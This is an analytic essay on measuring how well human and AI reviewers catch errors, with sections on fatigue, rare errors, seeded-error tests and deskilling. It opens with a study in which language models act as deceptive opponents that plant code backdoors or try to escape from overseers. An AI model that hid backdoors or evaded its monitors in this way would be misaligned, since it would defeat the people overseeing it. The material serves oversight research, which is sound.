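Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the interaction directly, but with language models on both sides. They had an overseer play four games against an opponent that tried to defeat the oversight. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden flaw in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping.

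The team converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. An overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

so an overseer rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time. Each model got one rating as overseer and another as opponent. The team then fitted lines to show how both ratings rise with a model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. In Debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the opponent much more than the overseer.

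Engels and colleagues used these fitted win rates and lines to predict the success of a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. They multiplied the chances of success at each step and looked for the number of steps that made overall success most likely. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the predicted success rate was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate's rate is highest partly because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

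Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, so their estimates for the whole chain rest on assumptions. They assumed that every model in the chain lies exactly on the fitted lines and that ratings never level off, although in a simple counting game they found that ratings did level off once models had discovered the winning strategy. They also assumed that the steps are independent, while acknowledging that real steps may not be. If two steps each succeed 70% of the time and are independent, the chain succeeds 49% of the time. It could succeed as much as 70% of the time if both steps fail in the same situations, or as little as 40% if they never do.

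A win rate can also combine inputs that a simulation should keep separate. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked, not because working flaws were harder to spot. A modeller who used the win rate as the simulated overseer's detection rate would wrongly conclude that stronger opponents' flaws were harder to spot.

This study has a much firmer basis than Turan's fatigue curve because its lines depend on how the models actually played. But no people took part, and the opponents were deceptive only because they were instructed to be. The results can inform a simulation of AI systems that check each other's work in similar games. A simulation with a human overseer would need results from people playing the same games.

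### Dates and model names

Measurements of AI go out of date quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. With k = 0.6, that model would fail 93% of 8-hour tasks, whereas one with a 27-hour horizon would fail 28%. People in a simulation that uses the first failure rate would redo nearly everything the AI produces, while those in a simulation that uses the second would look for errors in mostly sound work.

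The AI can change considerably during a single study of reviewers. If the trend continues, the horizon will double twice in about seven months, and the error rate on 8-hour tasks will fall from 28% to 14%. Reviewers would then have half as many errors to find, and may miss a larger share of them because errors would be rarer.

However, the error rate in the reviewer's queue may not fall. In each of the formulas above, it depends only on the length of the task relative to the horizon. If people delegate tasks twice as long whenever the horizon doubles, the share of wrong results stays the same, but each result takes longer to check. To project an error rate, a modeller therefore also has to project how long the tasks people delegate will be.

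A measured value needs the model's name as well as a date, because several models of very different ability are in use at any time. It also needs the version of the test. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the estimated horizons changed too, and METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. A complete entry in a simulation's parameter table might read "50% horizon of about 50 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original tasks, March 2025". A later reader can then judge whether the value still applies, and can repeat the measurement if the model still exists.

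## Measuring how well reviewers catch errors and how they tire

People are harder to measure than AI models because a reviewer may get through only a hundred items in a session, learns from them, gets tired, and can behave differently in a test than at work. Researchers have studied programmers checking an agent's code, doctors dismissing alerts and radiologists reading scans, but none of the studies below provides a full fatigue curve for people who review AI. Ten reviewers would be enough to test the steepest curve modellers have assumed. Testing a gentler one takes more reviewers and many more planted errors, which can change how people review.

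### Skill and caution

A reviewer's detection rate depends on how well they can tell errors from sound work, but also on how readily they reject things. The **sensitivity index**, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", measures only the ability to tell them apart:

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. The formula comes from a simple model in which each item arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects it if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Suspicion varies along a bell curve and is higher on average for errors than for sound items. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d'. A reviewer who can't tell errors from sound work rejects both equally often and has a d' of 0, whether they reject 5% of everything or 95%.

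*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives the example of an organization whose staff catch 50% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%, which makes d' 1.645. The table shows what the same staff would catch if they became more or less willing to reject items.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate when d' is 1.645 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 25% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 79% |

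The staff in the first and last rows have equally good judgment, but the detection rate alone makes those in the last row look much better. It can mislead in the same way when used to plot a fatigue curve. A tired reviewer may notice less, which lowers d', or may let more things through, which lowers both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A simulation that has only a detection rate can't represent this difference, so it can't show whether reviewers need a rest or a reason to be stricter.

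The index assumes that a reviewer's suspicion varies as much for errors as for sound items, and it has no finite value if the reviewer never raises a false alarm. Gan and Gan recommend a different index when that assumption is false.

### People checking AI output

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of people overseeing an agent. In the study, 36 people wrote six short Python functions with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

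Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable data, or 39%. They recognised another four but failed to repair them, which brings the detection rate to 45%. The detection rate suits a simulation where the reviewer only approves or rejects, because noticing a defect is enough. Fix rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a modeller should consider which kinds of error the simulated AI makes before using an average.

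In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often what they did, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task, couldn't have exposed the defect. In five cases they produced evidence of the defect but misread it. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, an assumption that fails when a defect is silent.

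Confidence was a poor guide to detection. Of the 43 missed defects with a confidence rating, 34 had a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, so a modeller can't replace a detection test with a questionnaire. Time was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that don't rise as an agent's work becomes more complex. That is easy to do, but the difference between the two averages overstates how much care improves detection, because repairing a defect also takes time.

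People got better during the session, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They saw their results in between, and some said this had made them more suspicious. A fatigue curve fitted to these six tasks would therefore show reviewers improving as they worked. Learning can easily hide any effect of tiredness over so short a session.

Another result bears on whether a run of sound work dulls attention, which the example with 200 answers left open. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the effect could be much smaller than it looks, or due to something else. If the effect is real, attention depends on what the reviewer has just seen, and a curve based only on the number of items reviewed has the wrong form.

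These detection rates transfer best to programmers who check small pieces of code with an agent. Four of the six tasks were defective, a far higher share than most reviewers face. The study counts only repaired defects as successes, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate or a d'.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) tested people who lacked the expertise to judge an AI's answers on their own. 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from an old version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of research questions written by the same model.

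Participants got 74% of the answers right without the list and 73% with it, about as well as they would have done by accepting everything GPT-4 told them. After their research, they were more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took that as confirmation. But they moved further towards its correct answers than its incorrect ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart.

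This is a reason not to assume in a simulation that more time per item means more errors caught. But the 74% can't be used as a detection rate, because different detection rates can produce the same score. Participants would score 74% if they rejected 20% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones (a d' of about 0.56), or if they rejected 50% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones (a d' of about 0.92). Recchia and colleagues published their data, so a modeller could calculate the actual rejection rates for wrong and right answers. The results would apply to laypeople in unfamiliar fields, but probably not to a lawyer who reviews contracts.

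### Approvals and alerts at work

Records of ordinary work cover many more decisions than experiments do, but they usually don't show which decisions were right. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later part. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, meaning that reviewers stop looking closely after many good experiences.

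The approval rate depends on three things, however. If p is the share of changes that are faulty, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, it equals

p(1 − D) + (1 − p)(1 − F).

Suppose F is 40% and p is 60%. If D falls from 90% to 79%, approvals rise from 30% to 37%. But they rise just as much if D stays at 90% and the agents improve so that p falls from 60% to 46%. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study.

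Yu and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence. Approval of code written by people in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. This argues against reviewers becoming more lenient in general, but it is also what one would expect if the agents got better. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review, which Yu and colleagues read as a sign of less effort. But reviewers mostly comment on problems, so better code would also attract fewer comments. A modeller could compare a simulation's approval rate with these records, but couldn't get a detection rate from them.

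Clinical software provides a longer record of people responding to requests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 clinicians in and around New York. They received almost 1.3 million reminders, for instance to offer a vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Half of the clinicians accepted fewer than about one reminder in five, and most accepted practically none of the drug warnings.

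With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. A clinician who accepts 20% would therefore accept 14% with one more reminder per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of visits per year made no difference. Only one of six newly introduced reminders became less effective after an early peak. It was about flu vaccination, so the season is a likely cause. In an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

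These results are more useful for choosing which variables the fatigue curve should depend on than for setting how steep it is. Turan's curve, like the one in the example with 200 answers, depends on how many items the reviewer has already seen. The clinicians' behaviour varied with how many requests came at once and how many were repeats. If people who approve an agent's actions behave similarly, a modeller should include those two quantities, and a company might gain more by removing repeated prompts than by shortening shifts. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, whose patients may also have differed, and they didn't check whether the dismissed alerts deserved attention, so some dismissals may not have been errors.

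### Rare errors

People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. In a 2005 laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the effect in searches for driving hazards, items in baggage and signs of disease in medical images.

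If the AI's error rate changes during a simulation, the reviewers' detection rate should change with it. Detection may also depend on how often each kind of error occurs. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

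Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) ran the best test under working conditions, reported in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a single laboratory session of about three hours.

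| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 88% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 27% |
| d', calculated from these rates | 1.37 | 1.79 |

The radiologists clearly missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, but the reason is less clear. They also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, which suggests that they wanted more evidence before calling something abnormal. Their lower d' there suggests that they were also worse at telling cancers from normal cases, but the difference of 0.42 could be chance, since its standard error is about 0.3 even if one treats all readings as independent. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* concludes from its own laboratory experiment that rarity mainly shifts the threshold and changes sensitivity very little. The clinic and the laboratory also differed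 in ways other than the number of cancers, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge.

Copying the fall from 88% to 70% into a simulation of people who review AI would be risky, because searching an image for a spot takes seconds or minutes and may have little in common with following an argument in a legal memo. Approving an agent's actions one by one is a closer match. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people in some search tasks get so used to pressing the "absent" button that they press it too soon. A reviewer might click "approve" too soon in the same way.

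### Time on task

Hospitals also have data on the effect of long hours. *Fatigue in radiology* reviews a study of 8,062 images read by 10 trainees on shifts of more than 10 hours. Senior colleagues later found major discrepancies in 2% of the reports from the last two hours and in 1% of the earlier ones. Another study, of 2.9 million examinations, linked longer shifts and higher volumes to more major discrepancies.

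The discrepancy rate doubled as a share of all images, but a detection rate is a share of only the images with an abnormality, so the drop in detection depends on how common abnormalities were. If 10% of images had a serious abnormality and every discrepancy was a missed one, the trainees' detection rate fell from 90% to 80%. If 40% did, it fell only from 97.5% to 95%. Images at the end of a shift may also be harder. And because hours and volume rise together over a shift, the trainee data can't show whether the fatigue curve should use hours or volume.

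Over shorter periods, it can be hard to tell whether a change in reviewers' decisions means they are doing better or worse. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, examined more than 170,000 readings by seven readers at an English screening centre. The readers recalled women for further tests 2.3% more often in the first 10 cases after a break than in the next 10. Roughly 1% of screening cases or fewer involve cancer, but these readers recalled between 3.6% and 5.9% of women, so most recalls must have been false alarms. The drop in recalls after the first 10 cases could therefore mean that readers missed more cancers, or that they had settled in and recalled fewer healthy women. Distinguishing these explanations requires the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at each point in the session.

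### The precision of a seeded-error test

The most direct way to get both rates is to plant known errors in work that experts have otherwise checked. Mitchell and colleagues propose doing this with the output of AI agents, and Gan and Gan explain how to turn the results into a d' and how precise it will be. With a standard approximation, the squared standard error of d' is

D(1 − D) / (n₁ h₁²) + F(1 − F) / (n₂ h₂²),

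where n₁ is the number of faulty cases, n₂ the number of clean ones, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the normal curve at z(D) and z(F).

For the organization that catches 50% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases gives a variance of 0.016 + 0.045, or a standard error of about 0.25. The clean cases contribute most of the uncertainty because only about five of them will produce a false alarm. Using 400 clean cases instead reduces the standard error to about 0.16. Using 400 faulty cases and 100 clean ones would reduce it only to about 0.22, and faulty cases are usually harder to make.

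Even so, the result is imprecise. A standard error of 0.25 means the true d' could plausibly be from 1.16 to 2.13, which corresponds to a detection rate between 31% and 69% at the same false-alarm rate. With 400 clean cases, the range for the detection rate narrows to about 38% to 62%. A test of this size can distinguish a competent team from a very poor one but won't reveal a slight decline over an afternoon.

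The test also measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A reviewer who catches every misplaced decimal point may still miss an agent that quietly deletes a backup. Gan and Gan advise planting the kinds of error the organization most needs to catch, and testing reviewers with the same information they would have at work.

### A study to replace the assumed curve

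A study of real reviewers could replace Turan's assumed fatigue curve for the kind of work Turan simulated. In each session, a reviewer would approve or reject 125 actions proposed by a coding agent, the same number as in Turan's queue. Experts would check all the actions beforehand and plant two errors at random positions in each block of 25. The most important comparison is between the first block and the last. Their midpoints are 100 actions apart, so the drop in detection rate between them is the loss per 100 items, which can be compared with the break-even value of 14.5 percentage points. After five sessions on different days, each reviewer would have seen ten planted errors in the first block and ten in the last.

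The order has to be random, and it should differ between reviewers. Otherwise the late errors might be harder ones, a serious risk when detection can vary from 8% to 75% between tasks. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* is the plan for a trial in English breast screening, where two readers examine every woman's images in batches of 30 to 50. Both normally go through the batch in the same order, so both may be least alert for the same women. The trial was to give them different orders. In the reviewer study, giving half the participants the reverse order would ensure that each error appears equally often early and late.

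Experiments should also control for learning, which outweighed any fatigue in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants should practise until their scores stop rising, and they shouldn't see their results until the end.

Workload and time on task normally increase together, but varying the pace of sessions can separate them. The 125 actions would arrive over two hours in fast sessions and over four in slow ones, with the same time limit for each action and a light, unrelated task in the gaps. If fatigue depends on the number of actions, detection should be equal at the end of both kinds of session. If it depends on time, detection at the end of a fast session should match detection halfway through a slow one, when the reviewer has judged only about 62 actions. Each reviewer would do five sessions of each kind in random order. The light task may act as a rest, so trying more than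 one would be worthwhile.

The number of reviewers needed depends on the claim being tested. Turan's curve, in the version where tiring starts after 25 reviews, falls from 100% in the early block to 20% in the late one. Ten reviewers would provide 100 planted errors per block. If their true catch rate were 80% in both blocks, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 percentage points, or 15 if each reviewer's results were somewhat correlated. Either margin would be small enough to easily rule out a fall of 80 points.

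A smaller fall takes more data. To tell a detection rate of p₁ in the early block from one of p₂ in the late block, the number of errors needed in each block is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of finding a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which is an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. For a fall from 80% to 65.5%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.226) / 0.021, or about 144.

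The formula treats every judgment as independent, but some reviewers are better than others, so one person's results are correlated. If each reviewer judges m errors per block, and ρ is the correlation between two of that reviewer's results, n must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, this factor is 1.9, which raises n to 274 errors per block and requires 28 reviewers.

| What the study should tell apart | Errors per block if independent | Reviewers with ten errors per block and ρ = 0.1 |
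|---|---|---|
| A fall from 80% to 65.5%, or no fall | 144 | 28 |
| A fall of 5 points from 80%, or one of 14.5 points | 302 | 58 |

The last row is closer to what an employer wants to know, because the employer must compare the loss with the break-even value rather than zero.

The same people review both blocks, but the calculation behind these numbers treats them as different people. If reviewers differ only in general skill, those differences cancel out and about 13 reviewers would be enough for the first row. The figure of 28 is right if each person has good and bad spells that affect one block and not the other. The value of ρ is a guess that a pilot study could replace. The formula also ignores differences in difficulty between errors and becomes inaccurate for detection rates near 0% or 100%. Testing whether the fall is 14.5 points steeper on one schedule than on the other would take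 about twice as many errors per block, because it compares four detection rates instead of two.

For a design this complicated, the safest method is to simulate the study thousands of times with assumed effects and count how often the planned analysis detects them. Recchia and colleagues did this and concluded that 106 participants would give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four correct answers out of 48.

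### Too many planted errors

The main difficulty with this study is that 8% of the actions are errors. That might be realistic, or even low, for reviewers who check an agent's longer pieces of work, but dangerous actions are much rarer. If the experiment makes them common, participants will probably catch more of them than they would at work. The measured loss per 100 items could also be too high or too low, because participants can't fall into the habit of approving everything when about one action in twelve is bad.

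Keeping errors rare makes the study much longer. With 28 reviewers and ten errors per block, the study needs 560 planted errors in the two blocks. At an error rate of 8%, each reviewer does five sessions. At 1%, each would need 40 sessions, and together they would review 140,000 actions instead of 17,500.

Rarity may affect mainly the threshold, so one remedy is to measure d' with frequent errors and combine it with the false-alarm rate from ordinary work to estimate the detection rate. The data from Evans and colleagues provide a rough test. The laboratory d' of 1.79 and the clinic's false-alarm rate of 20% predict a detection rate of 83% in the clinic, but the radiologists caught only 70% of cancers there. With 50 cancers, this gap could be due to chance. If it isn't, the method would overestimate how many errors reviewers catch.

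Another approach is to plant errors at different rates for different groups of reviewers, say 2%, 4% and 8%, and extrapolate the trend down to the natural rate. This also requires an assumption about the shape of the trend, so the study should include at least a few reviewers who see errors about as rarely as they would at work.

Planting errors in live work is more realistic, because reviewers do their normal job and the planted cases arrive slowly over weeks or months. In the study by Evans and colleagues, the radiologists had consented in advance to take part, but they learned that a case was planted only if they tried to report it as abnormal. None of them said they recognised a planted case. The preparation was laborious, because the team had to invent names, birth dates and records for each case and keep the results out of the official files. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals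 could plant cases routinely to check quality.

Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. The system inserts pictures of weapons and explosives into the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have caught one. It must have produced a huge amount of data on how detection changes over a shift, but the performance data are classified, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

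Their own experiments also show that planting errors changes the detection rate it is supposed to measure. Students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and the researchers added extra trials that always contained a target. Detection of the letter that appeared in most of the extra trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Detection of the more common letter improved even when students got no feedback, so withholding the results doesn't remove the effect. The effect may be weaker in real work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection in an earlier experiment but also produced more false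 alarms.

These findings suggest planting many kinds of error, so that reviewers don't get used to any one kind, and no more errors than the study needs. A company could also compare reviewers who get planted errors with others who don't, by having experts recheck a sample of what each group approved.

Live seeding should be easier with coding agents than with mammograms. Software can insert a dangerous action into the approval queue and block it from running if the reviewer approves it, as Anthropic did in its test of permission prompts. It can also record the action's position, the time and the reviewer's decision. A company with 28 reviewers who each judge 125 actions a day, with one planted error per hundred actions, would need 40 working days to reach the required 560 errors in the early and late blocks. Reviewers may gain or lose skill over that time, so the analysis would have to separate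 changes between weeks from changes within a day.

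## Measuring the loss of skill over months

Fatigue passes overnight, but a reviewer who has lost a skill needs practice to regain it. Few researchers have followed people for the months it takes to measure such a loss. The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After doctors began to use AI for some patients, they found adenomas in a smaller share of the patients they examined without it than they had before. This is a reason to worry about lost skill, but modellers can't get a rate of decline from it.

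### Unaided colonoscopy before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched it on or off at random for whole days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

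The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

These percentages are **adenoma detection rates**, the share of all patients, with or without an adenoma, in whom the doctors found one. If 40% of patients had an adenoma in both periods, the doctors found one in 71% of those patients before and 56% after. But if the share of patients with an adenoma fell from 40% to 31.5%, the doctors found one in 71% of those patients in both periods. Without a false-alarm rate, we also can't tell whether the doctors' skill or their caution changed.

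### Other explanations for the fall

The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. But the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come to be examined, and the mix of reasons may well have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and general trends over time as possible explanations.

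Workload is another possible explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. But these figures cover only diagnostic examinations, and some of the increase probably replaced screening, so the doctors may not have been much busier. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing or making less effort.

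Osmani also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly suggested that doctors who expect AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the examination. The doctors still did 648 of the study's diagnostic examinations without AI, compared with 795 before AI was introduced, so changed habits seem a likelier explanation than lack of practice, although these counts leave out screening.

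In examinations done with AI, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved without AI before its introduction. An earlier trial of the same software had found a relative increase of about 20%, which would have raised the rate to about 34%. Something therefore seems to have lowered detection in examinations with AI too. Hurried examinations or patients with fewer adenomas could explain this, but so could a loss of skill, because doctors using the software still rely partly on their own eyes.

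The fall also varied a lot between centres. The published counts imply falls of 12.1 and 8.4 points at two centres, and 3.8 and 0.8 at the others. Without the centre where the rate fell most, the overall fall is 4.5 points and the confidence interval includes zero. That centre started with the highest rate, 39.7%, so its fall may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

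### Studies that found no decline

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors for three years at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study included no beginners and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. The editorial also says that the fall in detection in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, but this is wrong because all 19 doctors in that study were experienced.

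*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by thirteen Norwegian doctors in three phases: before AI, with it, and after its removal. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three phases. The difference between the first and last phases could easily be chance, but the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

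Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. That doesn't explain the Japanese result, because AI remained in use there throughout. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that general improvement over three years could have hidden a loss of skill. Another possible explanation is that the doctors in Poland missed mainly small growths, which the Norwegian study didn't count. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination in Poland was almost the same before and after, though these are too rare for a precise comparison. Because the results are mixed, a modeller should include zero among the plausible values for the loss.

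### Why two measurements don't give a rate

If the whole Polish fall, from 28.4% to 22.4%, was a loss of skill, a two-year simulation still has to model what happens next, and many different curves fit those two measurements. The table uses an assumed gap of three months between the measurements.

| Shape of the decline | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
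| Single step | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Exponential, towards a minimum of 20% | 22% | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Exponential, towards zero | 22% | 18% | 11% | 4% |
| Straight line | 22% | 16% | 4% | 0% |

If the decline is exponential towards zero, the rate falls by the same 21% of its current value every three months. Two years contain eight such periods, so the result is

28.4% × (22.4 / 28.4)⁸ ≈ 4%.

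If doctors changed their habits as soon as the AI arrived, the curve would look more like the single step, and the rate would stay at 22.4% for as long as they kept using AI. Both curves fit the published figures perfectly.

Sampling error makes the forecast even less certain. The exponential curve towards zero gives 18% after two years if the true fall was 1.6 points, and less than 1% if the fall was 10.5 points.

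The assumed three months may also be too long. The study ran from 8 September 2021 to 9 March 2022, so the midpoints of the two periods are about three months apart. But a decline caused by AI could start only when the AI arrived, and if the centres worked at a steady pace, the later examinations took place about two months after it arrived on average. With two months instead of three, the exponential curve falls below 2% after two years.

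Budzyń and colleagues could split the 648 later examinations by month to see whether the detection rate dropped once and then held steady, or kept falling, but they don't do this in the main text. With about 216 examinations a month, however, each monthly rate would have a margin of error of almost six percentage points, as large as the whole fall.

### Skills fade without practice

Research on disuse provides a better reason to expect a gradual decline. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which found that unused skills decay faster for cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than for physical ones. Similarly, in a simulator study, airline pilots who relied on automation had kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills needed to fly without it. Because reviewing is mostly a cognitive skill, a decay rate borrowed from a physical task would probably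 be too low.

Another study that Gan and Gan cite tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach to landing. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. The pilots who practised more may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a simulated reviewer's skill should depend on recent practice as well as years in the job.

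Some regulators already require recent practice. US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, and licensed reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. To set such a minimum from evidence, a regulator would need to know how much skill people lose between practice sessions and how much each session restores.

### A model of retention

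Gan and Gan describe both processes with one equation:

y(t+1) = q y(t) + u(t).

Here y(t) is a person's or team's skill in period t, and u(t) is the skill that practice and training add. The **retention rate**, q, is the share of skill that survives one period without practice or training. If q is 0.9, a team with a skill of 5 that stops practising has 4.5 after one period and 4.05 after two. To stay at 5, the team must add 0.5 each period.

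Gan and Gan measure skill by the square of d', the index of how well reviewers tell errors from sound work. They square it because independent sources of evidence add up on that scale in their model. They then subtract the score of people untrained in the task, which they set at 0.25 in their example. This lets researchers estimate q from tests, unlike the decay rates that Di Santi and Florida chose for their NetLogo simulation.

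In the model, people keep the same fraction q of their skill in each period, so q² remains after two periods and q³ after three. Real skills may instead fade quickly at first and then level off, which tests at several intervals would reveal.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

AI may cause experts to lose skills they once had and keep beginners from ever learning them. Mitchell and colleagues are especially worried about beginners, who may not develop the knowledge they need to step in when automation fails.

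In the retention model, a cut in practice, u(t), can cause both. Suppose q is 0.9 per month, ordinary practice adds 0.5 a month, and heavy use of AI reduces this to 0.1. The table shows the share of errors people would catch without AI at a false-alarm rate of 5%. All the inputs are invented.

| | At the start | After 12 months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, ordinary practice | 74% | 74% | 74% |
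| Expert, heavy AI use | 74% | 46% | 30% |
| Beginner, ordinary practice | 13% | 62% | 74% |
| Beginner, heavy AI use | 13% | 25% | 30% |

Heavy use of AI eventually leaves the expert and the beginner with the same skill, but only the expert's score falls. The beginner's score rises from 13% to 25% in the first year, so a before-and-after study of beginners would find no loss of skill. To detect the 37 points the beginner failed to gain, researchers would need to compare the beginner with others who learned without AI.

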